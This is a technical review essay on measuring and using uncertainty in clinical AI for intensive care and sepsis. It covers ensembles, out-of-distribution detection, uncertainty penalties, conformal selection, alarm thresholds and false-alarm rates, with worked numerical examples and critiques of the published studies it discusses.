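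Festor and colleagues then applied the method to a sepsis model adapted from the AI Clinician, with 752 states and 25 treatments. The most visited states mostly had low epistemic uncertainty, and high values appeared only in less visited ones. This doesn't mean that every rare state had a high value. (Their text describes the visits as those in patients' records, but the figure's caption attributes them to simulated runs of the learned policy.)

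Counting past treatments is more direct, and a clinician can interpret "no record" more easily than a KL divergence of 0.3. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* groups 335,703 recorded steps into 200 states and considers 30 treatments in each. The 6,000 combinations of state and treatment average 56 records each, but some have none. For example, clinicians rarely gave vasopressors to patients who did not meet the criteria for sepsis at the time, so the model can't evaluate the drugs in many of those states. A display colors each range of doses according to whether the model accepts it, rejects it or has no record of it.

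To judge treatments that do appear in the records, the researchers trained 100 models on resampled patients. If a treatment has few records with mixed outcomes, its estimated value varies widely between models. The system rejects a treatment if its 100 estimates are significantly lower than those of the best treatment. This test makes the system look more certain than it is, because it treats training runs as independent evidence. Suppose two treatments have average values of 0.5 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. If we pick one run at random for each treatment, the treatment with the lower average will have the higher value about a quarter of the time. But with 100 runs for each, the test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, and more runs would lower it further even with no new patients. This may be one reason the system rejected 69.9 percent of the treatments that clinicians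 had given.

Grouping patients into states can also hide an unusual patient. The system assigns every patient to the nearest of the 200 states, however poor the match, and a state contains about 1,700 records on average. The heart transplant patient from the earlier example could be grouped with ordinary pneumonia patients, and the display would then show many precedents for her treatment.

### Tests on unfamiliar patients

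An out-of-distribution patient is unlike those the model trained on, for instance because of a new disease, whereas a rare state still appears in the training data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether uncertainty scores identify out-of-distribution patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, each summarized in 588 numbers. They left one group of patients out of the training data at a time and checked whether uncertainty scores were higher for that group.

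They tested an ordinary neural network, a recalibrated version of it, logistic regression, two methods that vary a network's parameters at random, and three kinds of ensemble, including a bootstrapped ensemble, which works on the same principle as the 25 sepsis models. They scored uncertainty by entropy, by the highest predicted probability and, where a method made several predictions, by the disagreement among them. For comparison, they included two density estimators, which measure how well a patient fits the training data, regardless of the prediction task.

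The groups differed by sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis, and in MIMIC-III the researchers also tested newborns. The table shows five of the MIMIC-III groups. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well the models predicted death in a group they had not trained on. This column excludes one method that predicted poorly even for familiar patients. The other methods had AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.85 on the full MIMIC-III data.

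| Group left out of training | Size relative to full training set | Variables that differed significantly | Did uncertainty identify the group? | AUC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 15% | 70% | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
| Elective admissions | 13% | 64% | No | 0.86–0.88 |
| Emergency admissions | 87% | 59% | No | 0.71–0.75 |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 20% | 57% | No | 0.77–0.78 |
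| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | No | 0.81 |

The methods could distinguish only newborns from familiar patients. Even the density estimators failed on the other groups, though less badly than the other methods. Ulmer and colleagues use emergency patients to illustrate how this failure could cause harm. Predictions for these patients were much worse than usual, but the uncertainty scores were barely better than random guessing at identifying them. Excluding emergencies also left only about 2,000 stays for training, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. The result is still relevant, because the scores should reveal a lack of data.

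Models can predict well even for patients unlike those in the training data. The elective patients differed from the training data in most variables, yet the models predicted their deaths very well. This also happened when Ulmer and colleagues trained models on one database and tested them on the other. The patients in the two databases hardly overlapped in a plot of their data, but most models still had an AUC of 0.87. The density estimators were best at telling the databases apart. A few other methods, including the bootstrapped ensemble, did somewhat better when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on the other database.

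The researchers also corrupted the data by multiplying one randomly chosen variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most methods, uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme, when it should have risen, so the models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the originals.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná repeated these tests with 24 detection methods and three types of network in *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023). The table shows four combinations, all trained on MIMIC-IV. Here the AUC is the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher score than a familiar one.

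| Detection method | Patients from eICU | Patients from outside the heart unit | Patients aged 70 or under | One variable multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability, simple network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Highest predicted probability, transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Distance from the training data, residual network | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
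| Autoencoder (density estimator) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The 0.13 in the top row means that the simple network was more confident about the patient from the other database in 87 percent of pairs. Measuring the distance to the training data almost solved this problem. But no method did well on the age groups, probably because many patients on either side of the cut-off are similar. Failing to separate a 69-year-old from a 71-year-old may do no harm. The results for corrupted data are harder to excuse. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one variable in MIMIC-IV by ten, the best method's AUC was only 0.78.

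Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) got better results with density estimators in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, and recommend them over the uncertainty of a prediction model. They trained several on data from patients' last day in an Amsterdam intensive care unit. The best, a normalizing flow, identified patients on vasopressors or drugs that strengthen the heartbeat as unfamiliar with an AUC of up to 0.98, and Covid-19 patients with an AUC above 0.90. However, everyone in the training data was about to leave intensive care, so the unfamiliar patients were also much sicker, and density may have largely measured severity. The performance also did not carry over to tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, where a normalizing flow had an AUC of 0.32 on patients from outside the heart unit, which is worse than chance.

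Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on newborns, the easiest group in the earlier study. Disagreement among the networks separated newborns from the other patients with an AUC of 0.75. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with 5,357 newborns and 44 variables. Age is one of those variables, so a rule that checks the patient's age would separate the groups perfectly.

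These tests all concern predictions of death or readmission. κ and the sepsis ensemble's score may behave differently, but neither Shen and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues report how the scores respond to a group left out of training. They could find out by removing all patients with liver failure, for example, retraining the models, and comparing those patients' scores before and after.

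### How a network can be confident far from its data

A prediction model learns where to draw the line between outcomes, and its confidence depends largely on how far a patient is from that line. It doesn't check how many similar patients it has seen. Suppose three models predict the risk of death from lactate alone:

logit(risk) = −3 + w · lactate

The three models have learned slightly different values of *w*, namely 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their predictions and uncertainty change with lactate as follows:

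| Lactate (mmol/L) | Predicted risk of death | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35%, 50%, 65% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 99.3%, 99.9%, 99.99% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 200 | All nearly 100% | 0 | 0 |

A lactate of 200 mmol/L is impossible and probably means someone left out a decimal point. The models' uncertainty should be highest for this patient, but both measures of it are zero. The networks that Ulmer and colleagues tested are more complicated, but they also divide patients into regions that can extend indefinitely beyond the training data. Averaging several networks widens the zone of high uncertainty around the boundaries, but uncertainty stays low in much of the area beyond that zone.

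If one of the three models had learned a negative *w*, it would predict almost no risk at a lactate of 200, and disagreement would be very high. Models trained on similar data seldom differ that much. One type of ensemble in *Trust Issues* pulls each model toward a different random starting point to make the models more diverse. It was better at detecting corrupted values but slightly worse at predicting death.

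Overconfidence also depends on the type of network. Transformers were less overconfident than simpler networks in tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, although in a toy example their confidence still rose in some directions away from the data. SAFER also uses attention, the main component of transformers, so it may be less prone to overconfidence. But a low κ is still not evidence that the training data contained similar patients, because SAFER's two modules can produce the same treatment with high confidence for an unfamiliar patient.

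### Telling sparse data from ambiguous treatment

A high score could come from a lack of similar patients or from many similar patients with conflicting treatments. Several checks can help to distinguish these causes:

| Check | Few similar patients | Ambiguous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | Usually high, but can be low | Low if there are many records |
| Entropy of the predicted outcome | High or low | High if outcomes vary, low if almost everyone dies |
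| Density of similar records | Low | Often normal |
| Adding similar patients | Uncertainty falls | Uncertainty remains |
| Recording a missing variable | Little effect | Uncertainty falls if the variable explains the treatments |

Adding data is the most informative check. If each model in an ensemble estimates a patient's chance of survival from its own *n* similar patients, the models' disagreement is roughly 1/(2n), provided *n* isn't very small. It falls from 0.025 with 20 similar patients to about 0.006 with 80. But when the treatment is ambiguous, adding more records in the same proportions doesn't change κ. The two patients in shock from the previous section had a κ of 0.51, and it would still be 0.51 with thousands of such records.

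Researchers can run a version of this check on existing data by training on a quarter of it, then half, then all of it, and seeing where the uncertainty falls. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) varies the size of the training set in this way for disease detection, using up to 100,000 cases from MIMIC-IV and three types of data. In a sepsis model, researchers would have to track uncertainty separately for different kinds of decline, because doubling the number of survivors with mild sepsis could lower the average uncertainty without adding any useful precedent for a patient with liver failure.

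Formulas that split uncertainty into two parts may not fully separate its causes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the standard method for ensembles, which splits uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement between models. On a large set of photographs, the two parts had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, so they carried nearly the same information. The sepsis ensemble may separate them better, since entropy fell before death while disagreement rose. But this pattern is in group averages, and the two parts could still be hard to tell apart in one patient. Some systems don't attempt a split. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) ranks intensive-care patients by a single entropy score, which can be high for either reason.

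Density estimates become less reliable as the number of variables grows. Suppose a model measures how far a patient is from the average by adding up the squared deviations of 41 independent variables, each measured in standard deviations. The total averages about 41 across patients, with a standard deviation of about 9. If one value is four standard deviations from normal and the rest are typical, the total is about 56, which is less than two standard deviations above average. With only four variables, the same abnormal value would put the total more than five standard deviations above average. So a density estimator with many inputs can miss a patient who is unusual because of a single extreme value.

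Density estimators can also make the opposite mistake. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that they may flag patients from a small class as unfamiliar, even though those patients are an essential part of the data. In sepsis, the patients who died are such a class. An estimator trained mostly on survivors might flag many dying patients, including some with hundreds of similar patients in the training data.

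The hardest problem is that scarce data and inconsistent treatment probably occur together. The database contains few patients with any given unusual complication, and the doctors who treated them may have improvised. If it contains four such patients who received four different treatments, nobody can tell whether a fifth doctor would have agreed with one of the others. Only data from more such patients would show whether there is a common practice.

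The causes call for different responses. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians give little weight to a recommendation with high epistemic uncertainty, and watch the patient especially closely if aleatoric uncertainty is high. If the data are sparse, the doctor should therefore rely on their own assessment or ask a colleague who has treated similar patients. A missing fact, such as an ultrasound result, may settle the decision when the treatment is ambiguous.

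Developers also respond differently when data are sparse. They can look for similar patients in other hospitals, but outside data do not always help. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) moved prediction models between hospitals and found that the best approach depended on the amount of local data. With very little, it was best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it was best to refit that model to local patients. With plenty, the outside data added nothing. The same hospital could have plenty of data on ordinary sepsis and very little on patients with transplanted hearts.

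### Penalizing uncertainty during training

Instead of showing uncertainty to clinicians, developers can train the model to avoid poorly covered treatments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, do this in three steps. They first use past records to estimate how a patient's state will change after each treatment. They then calculate Γ, an upper limit on how wrong that estimate is likely to be for a given history and treatment. Finally, they subtract a multiple of Γ from the reward and search for the policy with the highest total:

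penalized reward = estimated reward − c · Γ

The constant *c* sets how cautious the policy is. In simple cases, Γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of similar records. Suppose the reward is the negative of the SOFA score and Γ is exactly 1/√n. One treatment has 100 similar records and an expected SOFA score of 8, and another has four similar records and an expected score of 7. Without a penalty, the policy chooses the second treatment. With *c* at 5, the penalized rewards are −8.5 and −9.5, so it chooses the first. The policy switches to the first treatment once *c* exceeds 2.5.

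Nanayakkara and colleagues also penalize uncertainty, but only when their system ranks treatments for the current hour. POLAR includes the penalty in the reward, so it also affects earlier decisions. A treatment loses value if it is likely to lead to a state where every later option is poorly covered by the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with two possible treatments at each of three stages. When the simulated clinicians chose the best treatment 95 percent of the time, the data contained few records of the alternative, and policies with a penalty did better than those without. When they chose it only 55 percent of the time, the data contained many records of both treatments. Small penalties or none worked best in that case, and large ones made the policy too cautious. The choice of penalty mattered less as the number of patients grew.

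They also applied POLAR to 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using the usual 25 treatments. Moderate penalties improved the estimated results, which were best at a *c* of 20, but a *c* of 50 made them worse. These estimates come from off-policy evaluation with importance sampling, and the reward was the SOFA score, not survival. The study included only each patient's first three decisions, so it provides little evidence about the late decline in which uncertainty rose in the other studies. Even three decisions allow nearly as many possible treatment sequences as there were patients.

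Modeling longer stays would require far more data. For one version of POLAR, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with about the fourth power of the number of decisions. Going from three decisions to 18 would therefore require roughly 1,300 times as many patients. This calculation treats each stage as a separate learning problem, so models that share information between stages may need fewer. The proof also requires the data to cover the states and treatments that the best policy would lead to. No penalty can help the model find the best treatment for a state if clinicians never gave that treatment there.

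A penalty is most useful when some treatments have much better coverage in the data than others. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, Γ may be high for all 25 treatments. Subtracting nearly the same amount from each leaves their order unchanged, and POLAR still recommends one of them. Unless the system also displays Γ, the clinician can't see that the recommendation has almost no precedent in the data.

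## Turning a changing score into an alarm

Turning an uncertainty score into an alarm requires a rule for how high the score must get, or how fast it must rise, before a clinician is alerted. Neither SAFER nor the 25-model ensemble has a tested rule for this. SAFER includes a statistical procedure, conformal selection, for choosing which recommendations to show, and Shen and colleagues offer a proof that it limits a certain kind of error. That error differs from a wrong treatment or a missed deterioration, and the proof assumes conditions that intensive care often violates.

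### Three rules for one patient

Suppose SAFER scores a patient every four hours for 48 hours. In the first 16 hours, κ is 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05, so her baseline is 0.05. She then slowly deteriorates.

A fixed threshold might raise an alarm when κ reaches 0.3. A baseline rule might do so when κ is more than 0.10 above the patient's own average from the first 16 hours. A cumulative rule adds up small excesses over several steps:

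C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + κ(t) − b − 0.03)

Here b is her baseline, 0.03 is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, and the alarm sounds when the running total C exceeds 0.10. The total starts at zero after the baseline period.

| Hour | κ | Rise above baseline | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | |
| 28 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 | Cumulative rule |
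| 36 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Baseline rule |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.38 | |
| 44 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.61 | Fixed threshold |
| 48 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.93 | |

The cumulative rule triggers the alarm 12 hours before the fixed threshold here, but this lead depends on the settings. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would have triggered the alarm at hour 24, before either. To compare the rules fairly, a researcher would have to set them to flag the same share of survivors, then measure how many of the patients who die each rule flags, and how early.

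The cumulative rule has no advantage when a patient's score rises suddenly. If the score jumps from a steady 0.1 to 0.5 in a single step, all three rules set off the alarm at once. The cumulative rule can also set off the alarm when nothing further has happened. In a survivor whose score settles at 0.10 after a baseline of 0.05, the running total grows by 0.02 per step and triggers the alarm after 24 hours.

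Rules that use a baseline fail if the patient is already in trouble on arrival. A patient whose score starts at 0.35 and stays there never triggers the baseline rule or the cumulative rule, while the fixed threshold triggers an alarm at the first step. Data errors can affect all three rules. If a mistyped laboratory value pushes the third score from 0.04 to 0.35, the fixed threshold gives a false alarm at hour 12, and the average baseline rises to 0.13, which delays the other two alarms to hour 44. Using the median of the first four scores instead of their average would avoid the delay.

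### How SAFER decides which recommendations to show

Jin and Candès introduced conformal selection in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). According to *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), conformal selection is used to pick out cases whose unobserved outcomes exceed a chosen value. For example, a company might use it to choose which untested molecules to try in the laboratory.

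Shen and colleagues adapt the method to pick out cases with low uncertainty. For each new case, they start from the hypothesis that κ is at least c, a cut-off the user chooses. If the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough, the system accepts the case and shows its recommendation. Otherwise it withholds the recommendation.

The evidence comes from a second model, which predicts κ from the patient's representation, and from a calibration set of other patients for whom both the predicted and the actual κ are available. The p-value of a new case is

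p = [ L + U · (1 + T) ] / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases. L counts the calibration cases that had an actual κ of at least c but a lower predicted score than the new case. T counts those that had an actual κ of at least c and the same predicted score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small p-value means that hardly any high-uncertainty case in the calibration set looked as safe as this one.

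The system then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with a limit of α · r/m, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. It accepts every case up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, 20 of which had a κ of at least c, and the system is assessing five new patients with α at 0.10:

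| Patient | Riskier-than-c calibration cases with a lower predicted score | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.015 | 0.04 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 0.066 | 0.06 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 0.075 | 0.08 | Yes |
| E | 17 | 0.175 | 0.10 | No |

The system accepts patient C, whose p-value is over her limit, because patient D's p-value is within his. If D's p-value rose to 0.12, the system would accept only A and B, and C would lose her recommendation even though nothing about her had changed. This may be acceptable for a batch of molecules, but it would be hard to explain to C's doctor.

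### The effect of the cut-off

Shen and colleagues tried values of c from 0.1 to 0.4 and measured power, the share of low-uncertainty cases that the system accepts. With c at 0.1, power stayed close to zero until α reached 0.7, so a user who wanted at most 10 percent of accepted cases to be uncertain would have received almost no recommendations. With a looser cut-off, which they don't specify, power reached 1 even at an α of 0.1, and the share of accepted cases with a κ of at least c levelled off at 0.1.

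That second result probably means that the system accepted everyone. In the example above, no p-value can exceed 0.21, because only 20 of the 99 calibration cases had a high κ. With α at 0.21 or more, all five patients pass, whatever their predicted scores. In general, once α is above the share of all cases with a κ of at least c, the procedure accepts every case. A plateau at 0.1 would appear if about 10 percent of all cases had a κ above the cut-off.

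When c was 0.1, power stayed near zero for α up to 0.7. If the second model predicted κ well, power would be high even at a low α, so this result suggests that its predictions were poor and that roughly 70 percent of cases had a κ of at least 0.1. If so, about two-thirds of survivors must have had a κ that high, even if every patient who died did too. A fixed alarm at 0.1 would then sound for most patients who recover.

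### What the guarantee covers

Under its assumptions, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted cases whose κ is c or more, at or below α. A low κ shows only that SAFER's two modules agree, so this guarantee doesn't support Shen and colleagues' claim that "the expected fraction of incorrect recommendations remains safely bounded". If α is 0.10 and the system accepts 1,000 recommendations, about 100 at most should have a high κ. The guarantee would still hold if 300 of the other 900 were wrong.

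The guarantee also doesn't limit missed deteriorations. A patient whose condition is collapsing may have a low κ, for instance if clinicians treat everyone in that state alike, and accepting the case would then be correct by the system's own standard. If a hospital treated every withheld recommendation as an alarm, the guarantee would limit how many of the patients without an alarm have a high κ, but it would not limit false alarms.

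Applying the method to κ is also odd. In Jin and Candès's setting, the outcome is unknown when the user has to choose, but SAFER can compute κ for a new patient by running both modules. Shen and colleagues point out that this doesn't require knowing which treatment the patient received. The system could therefore compare κ with c directly and avoid the errors that the procedure controls, which come from predicting κ with a second model.

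The method would be more useful with an outcome that clinicians don't know at the bedside. Experts could be paid to judge whether each recommendation in a calibration set was acceptable, and the system could then test the hypothesis that a new recommendation is unacceptable. Jin and Candès describe a version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes that would suit this. The guarantee would then concern advice that is unacceptable in the experts' judgment.

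Even then, an average error rate may be the wrong one to control. According to *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), false-discovery control is useful for exploratory screening, but very risk-sensitive tasks such as diagnosis may call for controlling the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false selection. A simple way to control that rate is to accept only p-values up to α/m. In the five-patient example, that limit is 0.02, so only A and B pass.

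The guarantee also becomes weaker if the system assesses patients one at a time, as it would at the bedside. With a single case, the false discovery rate is the probability that the case has a κ of at least c and the system accepts it. Suppose this happens for 10 percent of patients, which α allows, and the system accepts another 10 percent whose κ is below c. Half of the recommendations doctors see would then come from high-uncertainty cases.

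### How SAFER's data were split

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 80 percent of patients to training, 10 percent to calibration and 10 percent to testing, with no overlap. In MIMIC-III, this leaves about 355 patients each for calibration and testing. However, they write that they trained the model that predicts κ "on the calibration and test sets".

Taken literally, this is a problem because the theorem assumes the score predictor is fixed before the calibration and test cases come in. A predictor trained on the test patients' κ values will predict them better than it could predict a new patient's, so the reported power would be too high. The sentence may be a slip, though. The same passage mentions computing scores for the training set first, so perhaps they trained the predictor on that set and only applied it to the other two groups. The low power at a c of 0.1 suggests that any unfair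 advantage was small. Someone could check how the predictor was trained in their public code.

### Repeated measurements, changing practice and new hospitals

Conformal methods require calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. Shen and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Three features of intensive care make this doubtful.

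SAFER's patients average just under 12 steps each, so 355 calibration patients supply about 4,200 scores. But a patient with a high κ at noon will probably have a high one at four o'clock, so these scores carry much less information than scores from 4,200 separate patients would. A similar problem arises in studies that predict premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, which often cut each recording into segments and let segments of one recording fall into both the training and test data. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026) kept each of 300 recordings in one group and got an AUC of 0.493, no better than chance.

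The same study shows that a conformal guarantee may be of little use. The system could answer "term", "preterm" or "either", and its answer was meant to include the true outcome 90 percent of the time. It reached 89.7 percent by answering "either" in 72.7 percent of cases. When it gave a single answer, it was right 62 percent of the time, although 87 percent of all the recordings came from term births.

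Clinical practice also changes over time. MIMIC-IV covers admissions from 2008 to 2019, and a random split mixes the years, so a calibration patient from 2018 can help set the limits for a test patient from 2010. In a working hospital, every new patient comes after all the calibration patients. If guidelines or drug choices have changed since calibration, κ may be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the patient.

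The effect of moving to a new hospital is the best studied of the three. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital for 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals in the eICU database and 58,879 patients from six care units in MIMIC-IV. Their models also aimed to include the true outcome 90 percent of the time. They compared patients with and without a certain measurement on record. With one shared threshold, the worse-served group missed the 90 percent target by 3 to 4 percentage points on average across hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points across units of the same hospital.

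Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gaps to about 2 to 3 points across hospitals and 3 to 5 across units. This corrects for differences between groups, but not for a group whose errors change between sites. The improvement also shrank when the researchers evaluated each eICU hospital separately, and for one of the three models, separate thresholds made the results worse. Pooled results can hide such failures. If predictions include the true outcome 97 percent of the time at one hospital and 83 percent at another of the same size, the average is 90 percent.

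### What newer methods repair

Treating the whole patient as one case solves the problem of repeated measurements. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, did this for brain volumes in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, who had scans at irregular times. For each calibration patient, they kept only the largest prediction error over all visits, scaled by the expected spread:

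R = max over visits t of |Y(t) − Ŷ(t)| / σ(t)

Here Y is the measured volume, Ŷ the predicted volume and σ the expected spread. A high quantile of R across patients sets the width of a band that covers a new patient's entire trajectory with, say, 90 percent probability. Each patient contributes one number, so it doesn't matter how strongly the visits are correlated.

The same idea would give an alarm threshold for κ. One could record the highest κ reached during the stay by each of 200 survivors whom the model has not trained on, and set the threshold at the 191st of these values in ascending order. A new survivor from the same population would then have at most a 5 percent chance of ever setting off the alarm, however many times the system checks. This makes the threshold higher, so it will catch fewer of the patients who die. The 5 percent is also an average over stays of all lengths, so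 the false alarm rate would be higher for long-stay patients.

A single threshold also doesn't account for how patients still in intensive care on day three differ from those on day one. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) recalibrates its predictions at set time points, using each patient's measurements up to then. A hospital could similarly set one threshold for the first day and another for the third, if it had enough patients for each.

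Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, keep the repeated measurements and accept a weaker guarantee. They give each past observation a weight fixed in advance and prove a lower bound on coverage that falls as the data depart from exchangeability. Their method would be more relevant to treatment because it predicts how much an intervention would change one person's next outcome. But it assumes that the probability of each treatment is known, as in mobile-health trials where a computer repeatedly randomizes each participant. Those probabilities aren't known for vasopressor doses in old hospital records.

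For new hospitals, Shen and colleagues point to weighted conformal methods, which give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new hospital's patients. The weighting can correct for a different mix of patients, but not for differences in how patients with the same record are treated or how they fare. Such differences can arise, for instance, when doctors at the new hospital limit care more often, and only local data would reveal them.

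### How many alarms would be false

The following figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them for an uncertainty alarm. Suppose that at each step, a survivor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over 12 independent steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46 percent. A model that gives a new score every hour would reach 91 percent in 48 hours. To keep the chance at 5 percent over 12 steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.4 percent.

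In practice, a patient's scores at different steps are correlated, which lowers the share of survivors who have a false alarm. If each survivor's score were either always high or never high, only 5 percent would have one, so the true figure probably lies between 5 and 46 percent. Hospitals could also require two high scores in a row, which would delay alarms by four hours. If steps were independent, this would cut the share from 46 percent to less than 3. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because the cause of one false alarm, such as a missing measurement, is often still present at the next step.

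Next, suppose 12 percent of patients die, as in SAFER's MIMIC-III cohort, and the alarm sounds at some point for 80 percent of them and for 20 percent of survivors. Of 1,000 patients, 120 die and 96 of these have an alarm. Of the 880 survivors, 176 have one. Only 96 of the 272 alarms, or 35 percent, are then true. The table keeps the sensitivity at 80 percent and changes only the share of survivors with a false alarm:

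| Survivors with a false alarm | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 69% |
| 20% | 176 | 35% |
| 46% | 404 | 19% |

Here, "true" means only that the patient later died, not that the recommended dose was wrong or that anyone could have prevented the death.

Well-calibrated uncertainty doesn't guarantee a good alarm either. Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, forecast six vital signs over the next six hours in MIMIC-IV patients. Their 95 percent intervals contained the measured value 95.8 percent of the time. Yet a deterioration warning built from these forecasts had an AUC of only 0.603, compared with 0.650 for a model trained directly to give the warning.

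### Systems that decline to predict

Selective prediction, in which a model gives an output only when its confidence is high enough, is more developed for predicting death and sepsis than for recommending treatment. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a simple form, in which the model flags a patient with sepsis for a clinician to review if it can rule out neither survival nor death.

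MedCertAIn, the system in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, predicts death in hospital from chest X-rays and the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. Its developers also train it to be uncertain about deliberately damaged data, such as records with added noise or reversed time and X-rays with inverted colours, and about cases in which the X-ray and the record don't seem to match. This is meant to prevent the overconfidence about corrupted records that Ulmer and colleagues found.

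To test the result, they ranked 1,242 patients by entropy, removed the most uncertain ones, and calculated the AUC for the rest. They repeated this for every removal rate from 0 to 99 percent and averaged the AUCs. MedCertAIn averaged 0.857, compared with 0.659 for MedFuse, the network it builds on. With no patients removed, the AUCs were close, at 0.835 for MedCertAIn and 0.819 for MedFuse.

So MedFuse did worse on the patients it was most confident about. This can happen because entropy is lowest when the predicted risk is near 0 or 100 percent. If a network seldom predicts a very high risk, nearly all its most confident predictions are for low-risk patients, and it is hard to rank the few who die above those who survive.

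The average also includes rejection rates that no hospital would use, such as 99 percent, which leaves only about 12 patients. A hospital that can review a fifth of its patients needs the result at a 20 percent rejection rate, and the developers stress that the right threshold depends on acceptable risk and review capacity. MedCertAIn's confidence was also less useful in younger patients, with an average of 0.72 at ages 18 to 45 and 0.86 above 60. All the data came from one hospital, and the test involved one prediction per patient, so it did not assess repeated alarms.

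COMPOSER does make repeated predictions. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, developed it to warn of sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead, and tested it on emergency and intensive-care patients from two American health systems. Every hour, before it calculates a risk, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with two reference sets, one of septic and one of non-septic cases. For each set, it computes

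p = share of reference cases at least as unusual as the new one

where a case is unusual if its internal representation points in a different direction from the others'. If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score.

In textbook theory, a non-septic patient who resembled the non-septic reference set would be labelled indeterminate at most about 5 percent of the time. In intensive care, COMPOSER gave that label to 25 to 28 percent of non-septic hours and 12 to 14 percent of septic ones. The gap is partly deliberate, because Shashikumar and colleagues searched for the reference cases that gave the best predictions, using limits on missing data and on prediction error, instead of choosing cases at random. The 0.05 is therefore a tuned setting, not an error rate. Abstaining seems to have caused few missed detections, since typically only about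 1 percent of septic patients had every hour before sepsis labelled indeterminate.

At the second health system's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. In a unit with 20 beds, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. The reduction can't all be attributed to abstention, because COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently. The share of alarms that were true was also nearly the same, at 24.3 percent for COMPOSER and 23.0 percent for the ordinary network, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms unless the two measures count alarms differently. COMPOSER also gives no further alarms for six hours after each one, a simple rule that could also limit repeats in an uncertainty alarm.

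When the developers took COMPOSER into emergency departments, they set it to catch 80 percent of septic cases. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that 20.1 percent of alarms at that setting were true. These figures are close to the invented ones above.

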